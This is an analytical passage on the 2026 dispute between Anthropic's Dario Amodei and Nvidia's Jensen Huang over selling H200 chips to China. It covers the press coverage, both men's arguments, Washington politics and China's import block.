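Several outlets relied on an article by Connie Loizos of TechCrunch. The American Bazaar, the technology site iGotOffer, and PC Gamer's *'I think this is crazy': Anthropic's CEO takes a potshot at Nvidia* all credit TechCrunch. PC Gamer also reproduced Amodei's hesitations and repetitions, so its writer evidently checked the interview. The American Bazaar and iGotOffer appear to rely on TechCrunch alone. eWeek and TechRadar's *'I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea'* could as well,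 because they print the same tidied version of the Boeing line without crediting anyone.

None of these five articles quotes anyone at Nvidia, and no reporter seems to have found displeasure inside the company. eWeek's doubt about the investment was speculation. TechRadar described an alliance that "explodes into global controversy", but its article is unreliable. It put Nvidia's value at $1.5 trillion, a third of the real figure, treated the promised $10 billion as already paid, and wrongly said Amodei had not named China. The next day, Reuters asked Nvidia to comment for a story that covered a chip bill and quoted the Davos remarks, but got no response.

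### Whether Anthropic could afford to offend Nvidia

Loizos argued that Anthropic was strong enough to ignore the usual limits on offending an investor. She also thought the AI race had become "so existential in the minds of its leaders" that such limits "don't apply anymore", as quoted in The American Bazaar.

She was right that Anthropic was in a strong position, with other chip suppliers and willing investors. That allowed Amodei to speak freely but doesn't explain why he chose to, since he had taken the same position in equally alarming terms a year earlier, when Anthropic was far smaller.

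The broader claim about limits goes too far, because Amodei and his staff were still choosing their words with some care. In the published quotations from the Bloomberg interview, he did not name Nvidia or criticise Sacks, and an Anthropic spokesperson declined to comment when Reuters asked about the chip bill.

### When a statement against interest counts as evidence

People are more likely to believe a statement if it hurts the person who makes it. For this reason, American courts may admit an absent person's earlier statement if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. iGotOffer applied similar reasoning to Amodei, noting that Anthropic depends on Nvidia's GPUs and concluding that "he likely spoke from the heart".

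The reasoning works only under certain conditions. The speaker must expect a cost and be free to stay silent, and the cost must be large enough to deter someone who does not believe the statement. A short formula shows why the last condition matters most:

odds of sincerity after the statement = odds before × (chance that a sincere speaker would make it ÷ chance that an insincere speaker would make it)

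Commentators disagree about what the remarks prove because they disagree about how likely an insincere chief executive would have been to make them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts with even odds that Amodei was sincere, and thinks a sincere chief executive would have made the North Korea comparison eight times in ten. If an insincere one would have made it only one time in ten, for fear of losing an investor, the odds that he was sincere rise to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 percent. If the risk was small and the likely benefit large, an insincere one might have made it six times in ten, and the odds rise only to 8 to 6, or about 57 percent.

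The formula also shows that two of the popular explanations conflict. One is that Amodei could speak fearlessly because Anthropic was so strong, and the other is that the danger of speaking is strong evidence that he was sincere. If Anthropic risked nothing by offending Nvidia, his criticism is weak evidence of what he believes.

### What Anthropic stood to lose and gain

Anthropic risked losing:

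- Nvidia's promised investment, if Nvidia could still back out;
- Nvidia's engineering help, and its goodwill during a chip shortage;
- the goodwill of the administration, which buys AI, regulates it and controls its export;
- some control over Claude, because an executive who compares AI hardware to nuclear weapons gives the government a reason to treat AI models as weapons too.

It could also hope to gain:

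- weaker Chinese competitors;
- more Nvidia chips for American buyers, including the cloud companies that serve Anthropic;
- influence with members of Congress who wanted tighter controls;
- a higher valuation, if investors accepted that AI was about to become as important as Amodei said. Anthropic closed a large funding round the following month.

Nvidia had strong reasons not to retaliate, since it had invested to win Anthropic's business from Google and Amazon. The administration could do Anthropic far more damage, and its officials were already hostile to the company when Amodei called its policy "crazy". His willingness to offend the government is therefore better evidence of sincerity than his willingness to offend Nvidia, although most of the coverage that expressed surprise was about Nvidia. It is still limited evidence, because relations with the White House were already so bad that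 one more criticism may have done little further harm.

Anthropic's treatment of its own customers is more informative. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are from China or other restricted regions. Chhabra told the Senate that no other leading AI developer had done this. Turning away paying customers certainly cost Anthropic money, which the Davos remark may not have. The ban also helped Anthropic commercially by making it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's answers. But it covered every majority-Chinese-owned business, few of which were building rival models. A company concerned only with its revenue would probably have chosen a narrower ban.

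Amodei held the same view before and after Nvidia offered to invest, which shows that the money did not change his mind. But Anthropic had Chinese competitors throughout, so he would have held the same view even if his motive were purely commercial.

Amodei may have had both security and commercial motives. Someone who expects AI to decide the balance of power has a reason to found an AI company and a reason to keep the technology from a rival state. Once the company exists, keeping the technology from that state also helps its business. iGotOffer allowed for both motives when it added that Amodei might fear Chinese rivals getting the chips.

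The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges the assumption that China would put AI to use faster than America if their models were about equally good. Its author has argued elsewhere that China is slow to spread new technologies through its economy. Calling Anthropic's position "dogma" implies that the company sincerely believes it but is mistaken. If the criticism is right, America would need a smaller lead in models than Amodei thinks.

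### The charge of self-interest

PC Gamer argued that Anthropic had "couched" a commercial complaint as a security concern because few people would listen to a company "moaning about potential revenue losses". It noted that Anthropic was forecasting $70 billion in revenue by 2028, but gave no other evidence that this was Anthropic's motive.

The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy* accused Amodei of "rent-seeking", or using government rules to make money by keeping competitors out, over his calls to regulate AI at home. It called his concern about chips for China "valid" and disagreed only about the remedy.

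Anthropic plainly stood to benefit from weaker Chinese rivals, but it is harder to say how strong that interest was in January 2026. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic rarely lost contracts to Chinese models. If that was right, Chinese competition was costing it little at the time, and a commercial motive would have had to be about avoiding future losses.

Those losses became easier to imagine in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model ranked above most of what Anthropic and OpenAI offered, and Moonshot then let anyone download it, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The critics' explanation therefore fits the second half of 2026 better than it fits January, when Amodei spoke at Davos.

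The benefit of extra chips for American buyers is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI, xAI and Meta depended more on Nvidia than Anthropic did, so they would have gained more from any extra supply. The January rule already required exporters to certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones. If that requirement worked, a complete ban would have freed few additional chips.

A second opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America*, pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for controls on chips that its competitors rely on. But a ban on sales to China takes no chips away from American companies and removes a rival bidder, which counts against the suggestion that Anthropic planned to hurt OpenAI and its other competitors.

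### The administration as the target

Headline writers disagreed about Amodei's target. Some named both Nvidia and the administration, while SiliconANGLE wrote that he slammed Trump. Bloomberg presented his remarks as criticism of a policy. Axios' headline, *"This is crazy": Anthropic CEO blasts AI chip sales to China* (2026), likewise mentions the sales but not Nvidia.

Bloomberg and Axios described Amodei's remarks most accurately. Nvidia cannot legally ship an H200 to China without a licence, so only the government could stop the sales he objected to. A later meeting also suggests that he was addressing the government. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported that three weeks after Davos he met Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren on the day she announced a bill with Republican Jim Banks to ban some chip sales to China.

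Trump's defenders accused Amodei of trying to damage the president, which is different from trying to change his policy. They made the accusation before Amodei spoke at Davos, and neither David Sacks nor the conservative activist Laura Loomer seems to have replied to the interview. Both were reacting to the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that the Republican congressman Brian Mast introduced after Trump approved the H200 sales. The bill would give two congressional committees 30 days to review and possibly block licences for advanced chips.

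On 15 January, the day the new export rule took effect, Loomer called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight". She wrote that its supporters in the media were largely "Never-Trumpers, ex-Biden staffers, and Democrat AI executives" such as Amodei. The same day, an account named Wall Street Mav claimed that Trump's opponents were orchestrating the bill. According to Reuters, the post singled out Amodei for hiring former Biden staff to push the issue. Sacks reposted it with the comment "Correct."

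The point about hiring had some basis because Chhabra had worked on Biden's National Security Council before joining Anthropic. The rest of the accusation was weak. A Republican wrote the bill, and all its co-sponsors at the time were Republicans, according to Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*. Amodei had written his 2025 article on export controls with an official from Trump's first term, and Chhabra had told senators that Biden acted too slowly. Mast told Sacks he was free to recommend H200 sales to the president, but said, "I advise the opposite."

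Model Republic, a newsletter connected to the watchdog group the Midas Project, suspected an organised campaign. About a dozen conservative accounts attacked the bill within roughly a day, often in the same phrases, and two of them made the same unusual typo, a lower-case L in place of the I in "AI". Several of the accounts appeared to have links to earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays people to post. The newsletter acknowledged this did not prove anyone had paid for these posts, and Loomer has denied taking money for hers. Nvidia would have benefited if the bill failed, but nobody has shown that it was involved.

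Despite the campaign and objections from the White House and Nvidia, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill with support from both parties on 21 January, the day after Amodei spoke, according to The Star's *Trump’s decision to sell AI chips to China under pressure* (2026).

Sacks had already accused Anthropic of something different, regulatory capture, in October 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company and that Amodei stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance. Sacks's two accusations are hard to reconcile, because a company that hopes to win favourable rules from an administration has good reason not to undermine its president.

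### Chinese commentators and the critics of September 2026

Chinese writers paid particular attention to the language about national security. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* surveyed their writing from early 2026, when the US Defense Department moved to blacklist Anthropic after a dispute over limits on military use of Claude. Several writers argued that American AI companies promote national security fears to show how important they are, and that this strengthens the government's claim to control their products. The survey cites Amodei's North Korea comparison as an example of such language.

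The second Washington Examiner article made a similar argument from the American right. After Anthropic lobbied for export controls on chips, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's own models, and Amodei objected. Someone who likens chips to nuclear weapons cannot easily object in principle when officials restrict who may use the models. He could still argue that these particular restrictions were misplaced, and the article itself called the officials' decision "inexplicable".

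If the security argument was only a business strategy, it was a risky one. Anthropic also accepted a damaging fight with the Defense Department over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. That fight was not about chips, but it makes it harder to believe that the company's leaders always put revenue first.

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay that called for slower AI development and new measures to widen America's lead over China. The Chinese newspaper Global Times gathered hostile reactions in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-weight models, which compete with it on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that a company's valuation rises when people believe its technology will decide the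 fate of nations, because it then seems like "strategic infrastructure". A research centre at Fudan University found that the proposals in one of Amodei's policy essays overlapped closely with Anthropic's commercial interests.

Liu's point applies to Davos as well, because Anthropic was about to close a funding round. But a chief executive's proposals are likely to overlap with the company's interests whether or not they are sincere. Global Times also chose its experts to support the Chinese government's position, and Chinese developers have an interest in buying better chips.

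Another commentator in the same article, the technology analyst Xiang Ligang, accused Amodei of contradicting himself by seeking both restrictions on China and China's cooperation in slowing AI down. The two aims are compatible if a larger American lead would make China more willing to negotiate, but not if restrictions persuade Chinese leaders that America's real goal is to keep them behind. Xiang's reaction suggests that this is a real danger.

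The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya made the same kind of criticism as Xiao. He wrote on 12 September that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026). Palihapitiya hosts the podcast *All-In* with Sacks, who made a similar accusation in 2025. Axios (2026) reported that Huang had said in July, without naming Anthropic, that some companies wanted regulations "to their advantage".

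Palihapitiya was writing about open models and a general slowdown, not chip sales, and Amodei had said in July that he opposed the sales but not open models. A slowdown would also restrain Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public and had strong reason to promise fast growth. A company near the front can still benefit when everyone slows down, because its rivals find it harder to catch up. Palihapitiya's suspicion is reasonable, but a slowdown would also preserve the positions of Google and OpenAI.

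Some of the distrust does not depend on Amodei's motives. In a post that spread widely in China that month, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu asked readers to guess what society would become if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. He wrote that everyone should have cheap and open access to the best models, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). His objection would apply even if Amodei was entirely sincere at Davos, because it concerns how much power Anthropic would hold.

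## Nvidia's reply and Huang's rejection of the nuclear comparison

Nvidia seems to have made no public reply to Amodei's Davos remarks in January 2026. In May 2025 the company had mocked an Anthropic blog post for its "tall tales" one day after it was published. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave his earliest answer with a known date on a podcast on 15 April 2026, twelve weeks after Amodei spoke.

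### Silence and praise in January

eWeek included no reply from Nvidia and instead restated the company's usual argument that restrictions push China to build its own chips and so create long-term competitors. Nvidia did not answer a Reuters request for comment on 21 January, but that request was for a story mainly about the AI Overwatch Act. The Ticker, a student newspaper, reported that Nvidia refused to comment on allegations about military use in the debate over that bill, so neither case amounts to a refusal to answer Amodei.

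Huang made his first appearance at Davos the morning after Amodei's interview, in a half-hour conversation with Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Jensen Huang, President and CEO of NVIDIA* (2026) shows that Fink did not ask about Amodei or export controls, and Huang did not mention either.

Huang praised Anthropic instead. He said it had made a "huge leap" with Claude (spelled "Cloud" in the automatic transcript) and that Nvidia used it "all over our company". Haider (2026) reported this as an endorsement in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Calls Anthropic's Claude 'Incredible'*. Huang also told Fink that rental prices for Nvidia's GPUs were rising, even for chips two generations old. He meant this as evidence against an AI bubble, but it also suggests that customers outside China would have found a use for H200s.

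Nobody at Nvidia has explained the silence. The company had little to gain from a quarrel, because it already had the export rule it wanted and Congress was considering a bill to tighten it. When reporters in Taipei asked Huang about the H200 on 29 January, he talked about whether Beijing would allow imports, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia H200 China sales await Beijing nod* (2026).

By March, Huang was criticising people with views like Amodei's, without naming them. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he said he had been surprised by how much influence "doomers" had in Washington. He distinguished people who are genuinely concerned from those who use rhetoric to scare policymakers, and said such rhetoric sometimes helps with fundraising and "regulatory capture".

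### The case Huang made to Patel

Patel spent more than 37 minutes of the April podcast on China. He told Huang that he did not know whether selling the chips was a good idea and that he liked to argue against his guests. He had argued the opposite side with Amodei, asking why America and China could not both have a "country of geniuses". His objections to Huang may not be his settled views.

Huang made his argument in pieces, between interruptions. In order, it goes like this:

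1. China already has chips. It makes 60 percent or more of the world's "mainstream" chips, and its AI chips are "essentially Hopper", the Nvidia generation that includes the H200.
2. China has spare electricity, so it can compensate for weaker chips by connecting four or ten times as many.
3. China has half the world's AI researchers, and better algorithms improve AI much faster than better transistors do.
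4. Withholding Nvidia's chips therefore cannot stop China from building powerful AI.
5. It does change the hardware that Chinese developers write for. Without Nvidia they will tune their models for Huawei, and because many of those models are open-weight, other countries will adopt them and buy the chips that run them best.
6. America would then lose much of the world's chip market as well as China's.

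Huang described AI as a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, cloud infrastructure, models and applications, as he had with Fink. He said America had to win every layer, and asked Patel why the chip layer should lose a whole market to benefit another layer. He later called the policy a disservice to the country "all for the benefit of one company". He did not name the company, but he and Patel had been discussing Anthropic. The charge is inaccurate because limits on Chinese developers also help OpenAI and Google.

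He also said nobody was proposing to ship everything to China, and that the United States should have the best chips, the most chips and the first chance to buy them, while Nvidia should compete abroad with the rest. His position is close to the policy the administration had adopted. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, David Sacks defended that policy on similar grounds, arguing that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that Washington keeps its leverage.

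Sacks's reason fits poorly with Huang's. Leverage means being able to threaten to cut China off, but Huang's plan requires Chinese developers to trust that Nvidia will keep supplying them. A Chinese company that takes the threat seriously will prepare to use Huawei's chips no matter how many H200s it can buy.

### Nuclear weapons, uranium and electricity

When Patel put the North Korea comparison to Huang, including the part about Boeing and the missile casings, Huang replied, "Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy." NDTV and other outlets reported this alongside Amodei's January remarks.

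Patel tried a milder comparison, saying that enriched uranium also has good and bad uses and that America does not want to send it to other countries. Huang called the analogy "lousy" and "illogical", but gave a reason only when Patel returned to it later: "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves."

Huang's argument is about whether an embargo would work, and it does not address how dangerous the chips are. If China could make equivalent chips in the same quantity, an American refusal to sell them would achieve little, even if Amodei were right about the danger. If China could not, Huang's reason for rejecting the nuclear comparison would be wrong, though the comparison might still be exaggerated.

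Patel was also wrong about uranium, because the United States exports low-enriched uranium for power stations under agreements that provide for international inspection. The comparison therefore supports licensed sales, with limits on quality and checks on use, better than it supports a ban. The January rule limits chip quality, but it relies mostly on exporters' certifications to check use, while the nuclear system uses inspectors.

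Patel then said that compute is "not a nuclear weapon, but it enables a weapon of a kind". Huang answered that the same logic would apply to microprocessors, memory chips and electricity. He had a point, because almost anything that strengthens a country's economy can also strengthen its army. But Patel replied that Washington already restricts the technology for making the most advanced memory, so it does distinguish between general-purpose goods by how much military difference they make. The two men disagreed about where AI chips fall on that scale.

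### Huang's claim about Mythos

A few days before the recording, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from public release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Patel said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. He asked whether a Chinese equivalent, running in millions of copies, would threaten American security.

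Huang said Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it", and that this kind of compute was "abundantly available in China". He gave no figures. Nvidia's engineers work closely with AI developers, so he may have had good information, but Anthropic does much of its training on other companies' chips.

If Huang was right, export controls could not have kept China from training such a model. But that makes it puzzling that an American company did so first, given the chips, electricity and researchers he said China had. Anthropic may have had better methods, and Huang called it "an extraordinary company". In that case, stolen or copied methods would be a bigger danger than H200s. Alternatively, the amount of compute may have been less ordinary than he suggested.

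Even on Huang's account, compute matters after training. Patel pointed out that a million copies of an AI hacker are much more dangerous than a thousand. He also argued that Anthropic's lead could give American companies about a month to fix their software before a wider release. Huang replied that this would work only if China had no compute at all. But a delay requires only that China have less compute than it needs to catch up at once.

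One of the two other protections Huang proposed was dialogue with Chinese researchers and the Chinese government about what not to use AI for. Critics of the interview called this naive because America would have no good way to check whether China was keeping any promise it made about its own computers. Amodei had raised a similar problem at Davos with agreements to slow AI down. Huang is right that there are few such talks, and they could still be worthwhile, but they are a poor substitute for being able to withhold the hardware.

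He also proposed a large industry of AI security tools, many built on open models, with thousands of agents guarding each powerful agent. Defenders will need such tools, but they will also need time to build and install them, which was why Patel wanted a lead.

### Whether China has enough chips

Patel's main evidence against Huang was that China is short of compute. Export controls deny Chinese factories the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, which has kept them at an older standard, 7 nanometres. Patel cited estimates that China has a tenth of America's compute as a result. Like Amodei, he also noted that Chinese AI executives complain of a shortage.

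Huang answered that Huawei had just had a record year and had shipped "millions" of chips, "way more than Anthropic has". Huawei also sells phones and telecoms equipment, so its record year is weak evidence about its AI chip business. All of China's developers have to share Huawei's output, so it is wrong to compare it with the number of chips that one American company has.

A few minutes later, while arguing that America was safely ahead, Huang said America had 100 times more compute than anywhere else, a far larger gap than Patel had assumed. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the AI Overwatch Act, quoted an estimate, evidently from a Chinese source, of "one to two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times. Huang's figure supports his argument that America would keep its lead if it sold some chips, but it weakens his claim that China already has all the compute it needs.

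Huang was closer to the truth than Patel about the quality of Chinese chips. Patel said Huawei's 910C had a half to a third of the H200's performance. By IFP's figures, the 910C has about three quarters of the H200's processing power and two thirds of its memory bandwidth. Huang's answer was that the Chinese simply "use twice as many", which on those figures would more than make up the difference if Huawei could make enough chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues' low estimate of Huawei's production capacity is a better objection to Huang's answer than anything Patel said about individual chips.

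Huang also said that Chinese chips of the same standard as Nvidia's Hopper chips are "plenty good", because developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper. The H200 is a Hopper chip too, so by the same reasoning Nvidia would be selling China hardware good enough to train today's leading models.

The argument about electricity has a similar problem. Huang said China has data centres that are "sitting completely empty, fully powered". Patel replied that the more chips such a country gets, the more compute it will have, and several critics made the same point after the interview. In America, a new chip may sit unused until a building and a grid connection are ready. If Huang's description is accurate, China could use an H200 immediately, because it already has the buildings and power but lacks chips.

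### Whether sales would keep developers on Nvidia's chips

Huang's fear of losing developers is more persuasive. Programmers who have spent years with CUDA, Nvidia's software for GPUs, have a strong reason to keep buying the chips it runs on. A country that cannot buy those chips has a reason to build an alternative, and its open models can help spread that alternative abroad. In the March interview, Huang named DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen as Chinese models that made original contributions, and told Stratechery that access to China was probably the American tech industry's most important geopolitical issue.

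Patel doubted that sales would secure this loyalty. Tesla and Apple sold excellent electric cars and phones in China, yet Chinese brands now dominate both markets. Huang answered, "We are not a car," and pointed to the x86 and Arm processor designs, which customers have used for decades because switching means rewriting software. He is right that changing computing platforms costs more than changing cars. But Patel had already noted that Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip.

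Huang said that tuning by Nvidia's engineers often doubles the speed of a customer's software. If so, a model that Chinese engineers had tuned for Huawei's chips might run at about half its potential speed on Nvidia's hardware until somebody adapted it. A large AI company would pay for that work, but a hospital or a ministry with few programmers might just buy the chip on which the model already ran well. Huang was thinking of such customers when he mentioned the Middle East and the "global south".

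To win them, Huawei would need chips to export and a product good enough to compete. Patel argued that Chinese chips stuck at 7 nanometres would soon face Nvidia chips several generations ahead. Huang replied that transistors matter less than people think. He said they accounted for only about a 75 percent improvement between Hopper and Blackwell, while the whole system became 50 times better (a figure he had earlier given for energy efficiency). But most of the remaining improvement came from Nvidia's own engineering, which Huawei would also have to match.

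Huang also changes what his figure for researchers means. He told Stratechery that half of the world's AI researchers "come from China", but told Patel both that China has half of them and that half of AI developers "are in China". The difference matters because many Chinese researchers work in America. Huang himself said that Chinese people make up most of the researchers in the AI labs. Those who work in California will keep using American chips whatever the US sells to China.

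The most serious difficulty is the Chinese government. Huang said in March that he was not surprised Beijing was now obstructing the sales, because "of course" China wants its own technology to develop. If so, American exports cannot keep China on Nvidia's hardware for long. Beijing can let Chinese companies buy H200s while the chips are useful and steer buyers to Huawei as Huawei's production grows. Huang could fairly answer that export controls made this easier, since Chinese companies overwhelmingly chose Nvidia when they were free to. But by 2026, reopening the market was unlikely to restore Nvidia's earlier position.

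Patel thought Huang was contradicting himself by saying both that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips were better and that China would do the same things without them. Huang replied that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That is consistent, but it implies that Nvidia's chips would leave Chinese developers better off. Huang first said that "better" meant easier to program, then conceded the point, saying, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

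Huang's critics concluded that he was treating Nvidia's sales as the national interest. That is a little harsh, because he did describe how the country might benefit. But when Patel asked him to accept that Chinese access to more compute was a potential harm, he responded by describing the harm of losing the market. He conceded only that it would be "not good" if China reached Mythos-level hacking ability first.

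Because chips are in short supply, selling them to China leaves fewer for American companies, a problem that supporters of the GAIN AI Act had pointed to. FDD Action favours the AI Overwatch Act partly because it would make the Commerce Department certify that exports do not reduce the supply to US customers. Huang told Patel that American developers get the first chance to buy Nvidia's new technology. That is less helpful to a company that wants more of the older chips.

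### Where Huang and Amodei agree

Huang and Amodei both want America to stay ahead in AI and keep the best chips at home, and both think highly of Chinese engineers. They agree that better methods quickly reduce the compute a given model needs. Huang concludes that clever researchers can overcome a shortage of chips. Amodei argued in January 2025 that developers use the freed compute to build better models, so whoever has more chips keeps the advantage.

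Huang and Amodei both used telecoms as an example. Huang told Patel that policies like those Patel was defending had driven America's telecoms industry out of most of the world. Amodei had conceded at Davos that spreading American technology makes sense for telecoms equipment, but not for AI.

Amodei and Huang disagree partly about facts, above all how soon Huawei can replace Nvidia. Amodei expects Huawei to need a decade or more to catch up, while Huang speaks as if it could already supply what China needs. Published production estimates support Amodei's view for the next few years.

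The disagreement is also about what kind of technology AI is. At a Stanford business school event, Huang described AI as a new type of software running on computers and said, "It's not an alien," according to The Singju Post. When Patel spoke of a "few critical years", Huang asked which years he meant. He then said that if those years were critical, America had to make sure the world built its AI on American technology during them. Huang was thinking about market share, while Amodei expects AI itself to shift the balance of power.

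A reader can accept Huang's view of AI and still oppose the sales. Software that finds thousands of security holes is a military concern even if nothing like a country of geniuses ever appears, and the chip shortage hurts American customers either way. But someone who accepts Amodei's forecast might still allow limited sales if they thought a complete ban would provoke China into something worse.

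Huang raised that possibility at the Stanford event, which Shimabukuro (2026) dates to 9 April, before the podcast came out. He said China can retaliate because America's energy industry depends on Chinese technology and minerals. America may want to take its marbles home, he said, but "they have some marbles too". This is one of his best arguments because it doesn't depend on Huawei's output or Nvidia's revenue, and data centres need a great deal of electrical equipment. It also helps explain why he prefers giving American companies a "head start" to denying China access altogether.

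### The "atomic bombs" lecture and the July interview

Huang returned to the nuclear comparison that spring in a lecture for CS153, a Stanford computing course, and the university published the recording on YouTube. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports him saying that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his family, "but I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". He called the analogy "stupid" and said that people who start from it "can't finish a thought".

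This is a weaker reply than the one he gave Patel. Most of those billion people have a graphics chip in a personal computer, and the January rule does not restrict those chips. Amodei was talking about large numbers of data-centre chips. Still, the contrast shows why the comparison sounds absurd to someone who thinks of a GPU as an ordinary consumer product.

According to Tom's Hardware, Huang also said that China's military would avoid American AI technology, just as the Pentagon avoids Chinese systems. Public documents give some reason to doubt this, since they show that Chinese universities with close ties to the defence industry have bought servers with Nvidia's A100 chips. The military can also use a model that a civilian company has trained. Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, reported an allegation by the Republican congressman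 John Moolenaar that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help with models the military later used. Moolenaar cited documents his committee had obtained from Nvidia. Nvidia denied having given DeepSeek such help.

Video Highlight's *Jensen Huang from NVIDIA on the Compute Behind Intelligence*, an automated outline of the lecture, indicates that the discussion turned to why American universities cannot get enough compute. The explanation given was that departments raise money separately, so no one has the budget for a large shared machine, not that Nvidia was failing to fill their orders. That may well be true of universities, but it does not apply to AI companies with billions of dollars to spend.

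Huang praised Anthropic despite his hostility to the comparison. He told Patel that he regretted Nvidia had not invested earlier and that "Anthropic's existence is great for the world". At a Milken Institute (2026) conference in May, he called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the first AI agent able to do really productive work. Agents use a great deal of compute, so Nvidia benefits from Anthropic's success even when the two companies disagree about China.

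By July Huang was arguing against fear of AI in general. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, he called predictions that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense" and urged officials to consult more than "one or two" chief executives. He did not name Anthropic or OpenAI. The same week, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the Chinese company Moonshot had probably trained its Kimi models on Nvidia chips, and the Commerce Department said it was investigating possible illegal exports of Blackwell chips. If Kratsios was right, one of China's best developers still preferred Nvidia's hardware to Huawei's. Huang could cite that as proof that Nvidia can still win in China, while Amodei could cite it as proof that Chinese developers need Nvidia's chips.

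## What followed the H200 rule in China and Washington

Amodei and Huang argued about whether Washington should let China buy the H200. In 2026 the Chinese government did more than Washington to keep the chip out of China.

### China's import block

Nvidia had told Chinese customers that it aimed to deliver its first H200s by mid-February, according to LexisNexis' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*. It planned to send 40,000 to 80,000 chips from existing stock and to open orders for new production in the second quarter.

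Beijing intervened before any chips shipped. On 8 January, Nusca (2026) wrote in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* that officials had reportedly asked some companies to halt their orders. The following week, the authorities told customs agents that the H200 could not enter China. Officials also summoned technology companies to meetings on 13 January and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. According to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, one person briefed on the instructions called them "basically a ban for now".

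China had been blocking the H200 for about a week when Amodei criticized the sales at Davos. His objection still mattered in practice, because Beijing could lift its ban at any time and later did relax it.

LexisNexis reported later in January that Chinese companies had placed orders for more than two million H200s. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Nvidia was demanding payment in advance because of doubts about imports. Nvidia denied this and said it would "never ask customers to pay for products they do not receive", according to All About Industries' *H200 in China*.

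Washington granted Nvidia a licence for small quantities in February, and by May it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the quantity of chips shipped was so small that "it's trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

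That month Beijing began to make exceptions. According to a report in The Information, summarised in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. For inference, officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

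This division suits the H200, which outperforms the H20 most in training. It also gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market that grows as more people use AI.

Beijing's preference is a problem for Huang's argument. He wanted Chinese open-weight models to run best on Nvidia's chips, so that other countries would buy those chips too. But Beijing wanted to run those models on Chinese processors, and selling H200s for training would do little to change that. Huang could answer that Beijing had learned from years of export controls not to rely on Nvidia. Even if he is right, relaxing the controls in January did not restore Beijing's trust.

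The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a *Financial Times* report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). For comparison, xAI had 50,000 at its Colossus site a year earlier. The United States had cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland and suggested Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

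### How many chips Nvidia sold

Nvidia's accounts show that its chip sales to China rose from almost nothing to a modest amount, then stopped. In the quarter that ended on 26 July, Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million (Nvidia, 2026). The company had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed, and had taken a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use.

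The same report lists $7.9 billion of revenue that quarter from customers based in China and Hong Kong, but most of that cannot have been H200 sales. The figure covers all of Nvidia's products, and Nvidia sorts this revenue by where the direct customer has its headquarters, so it also includes goods that went to other countries.

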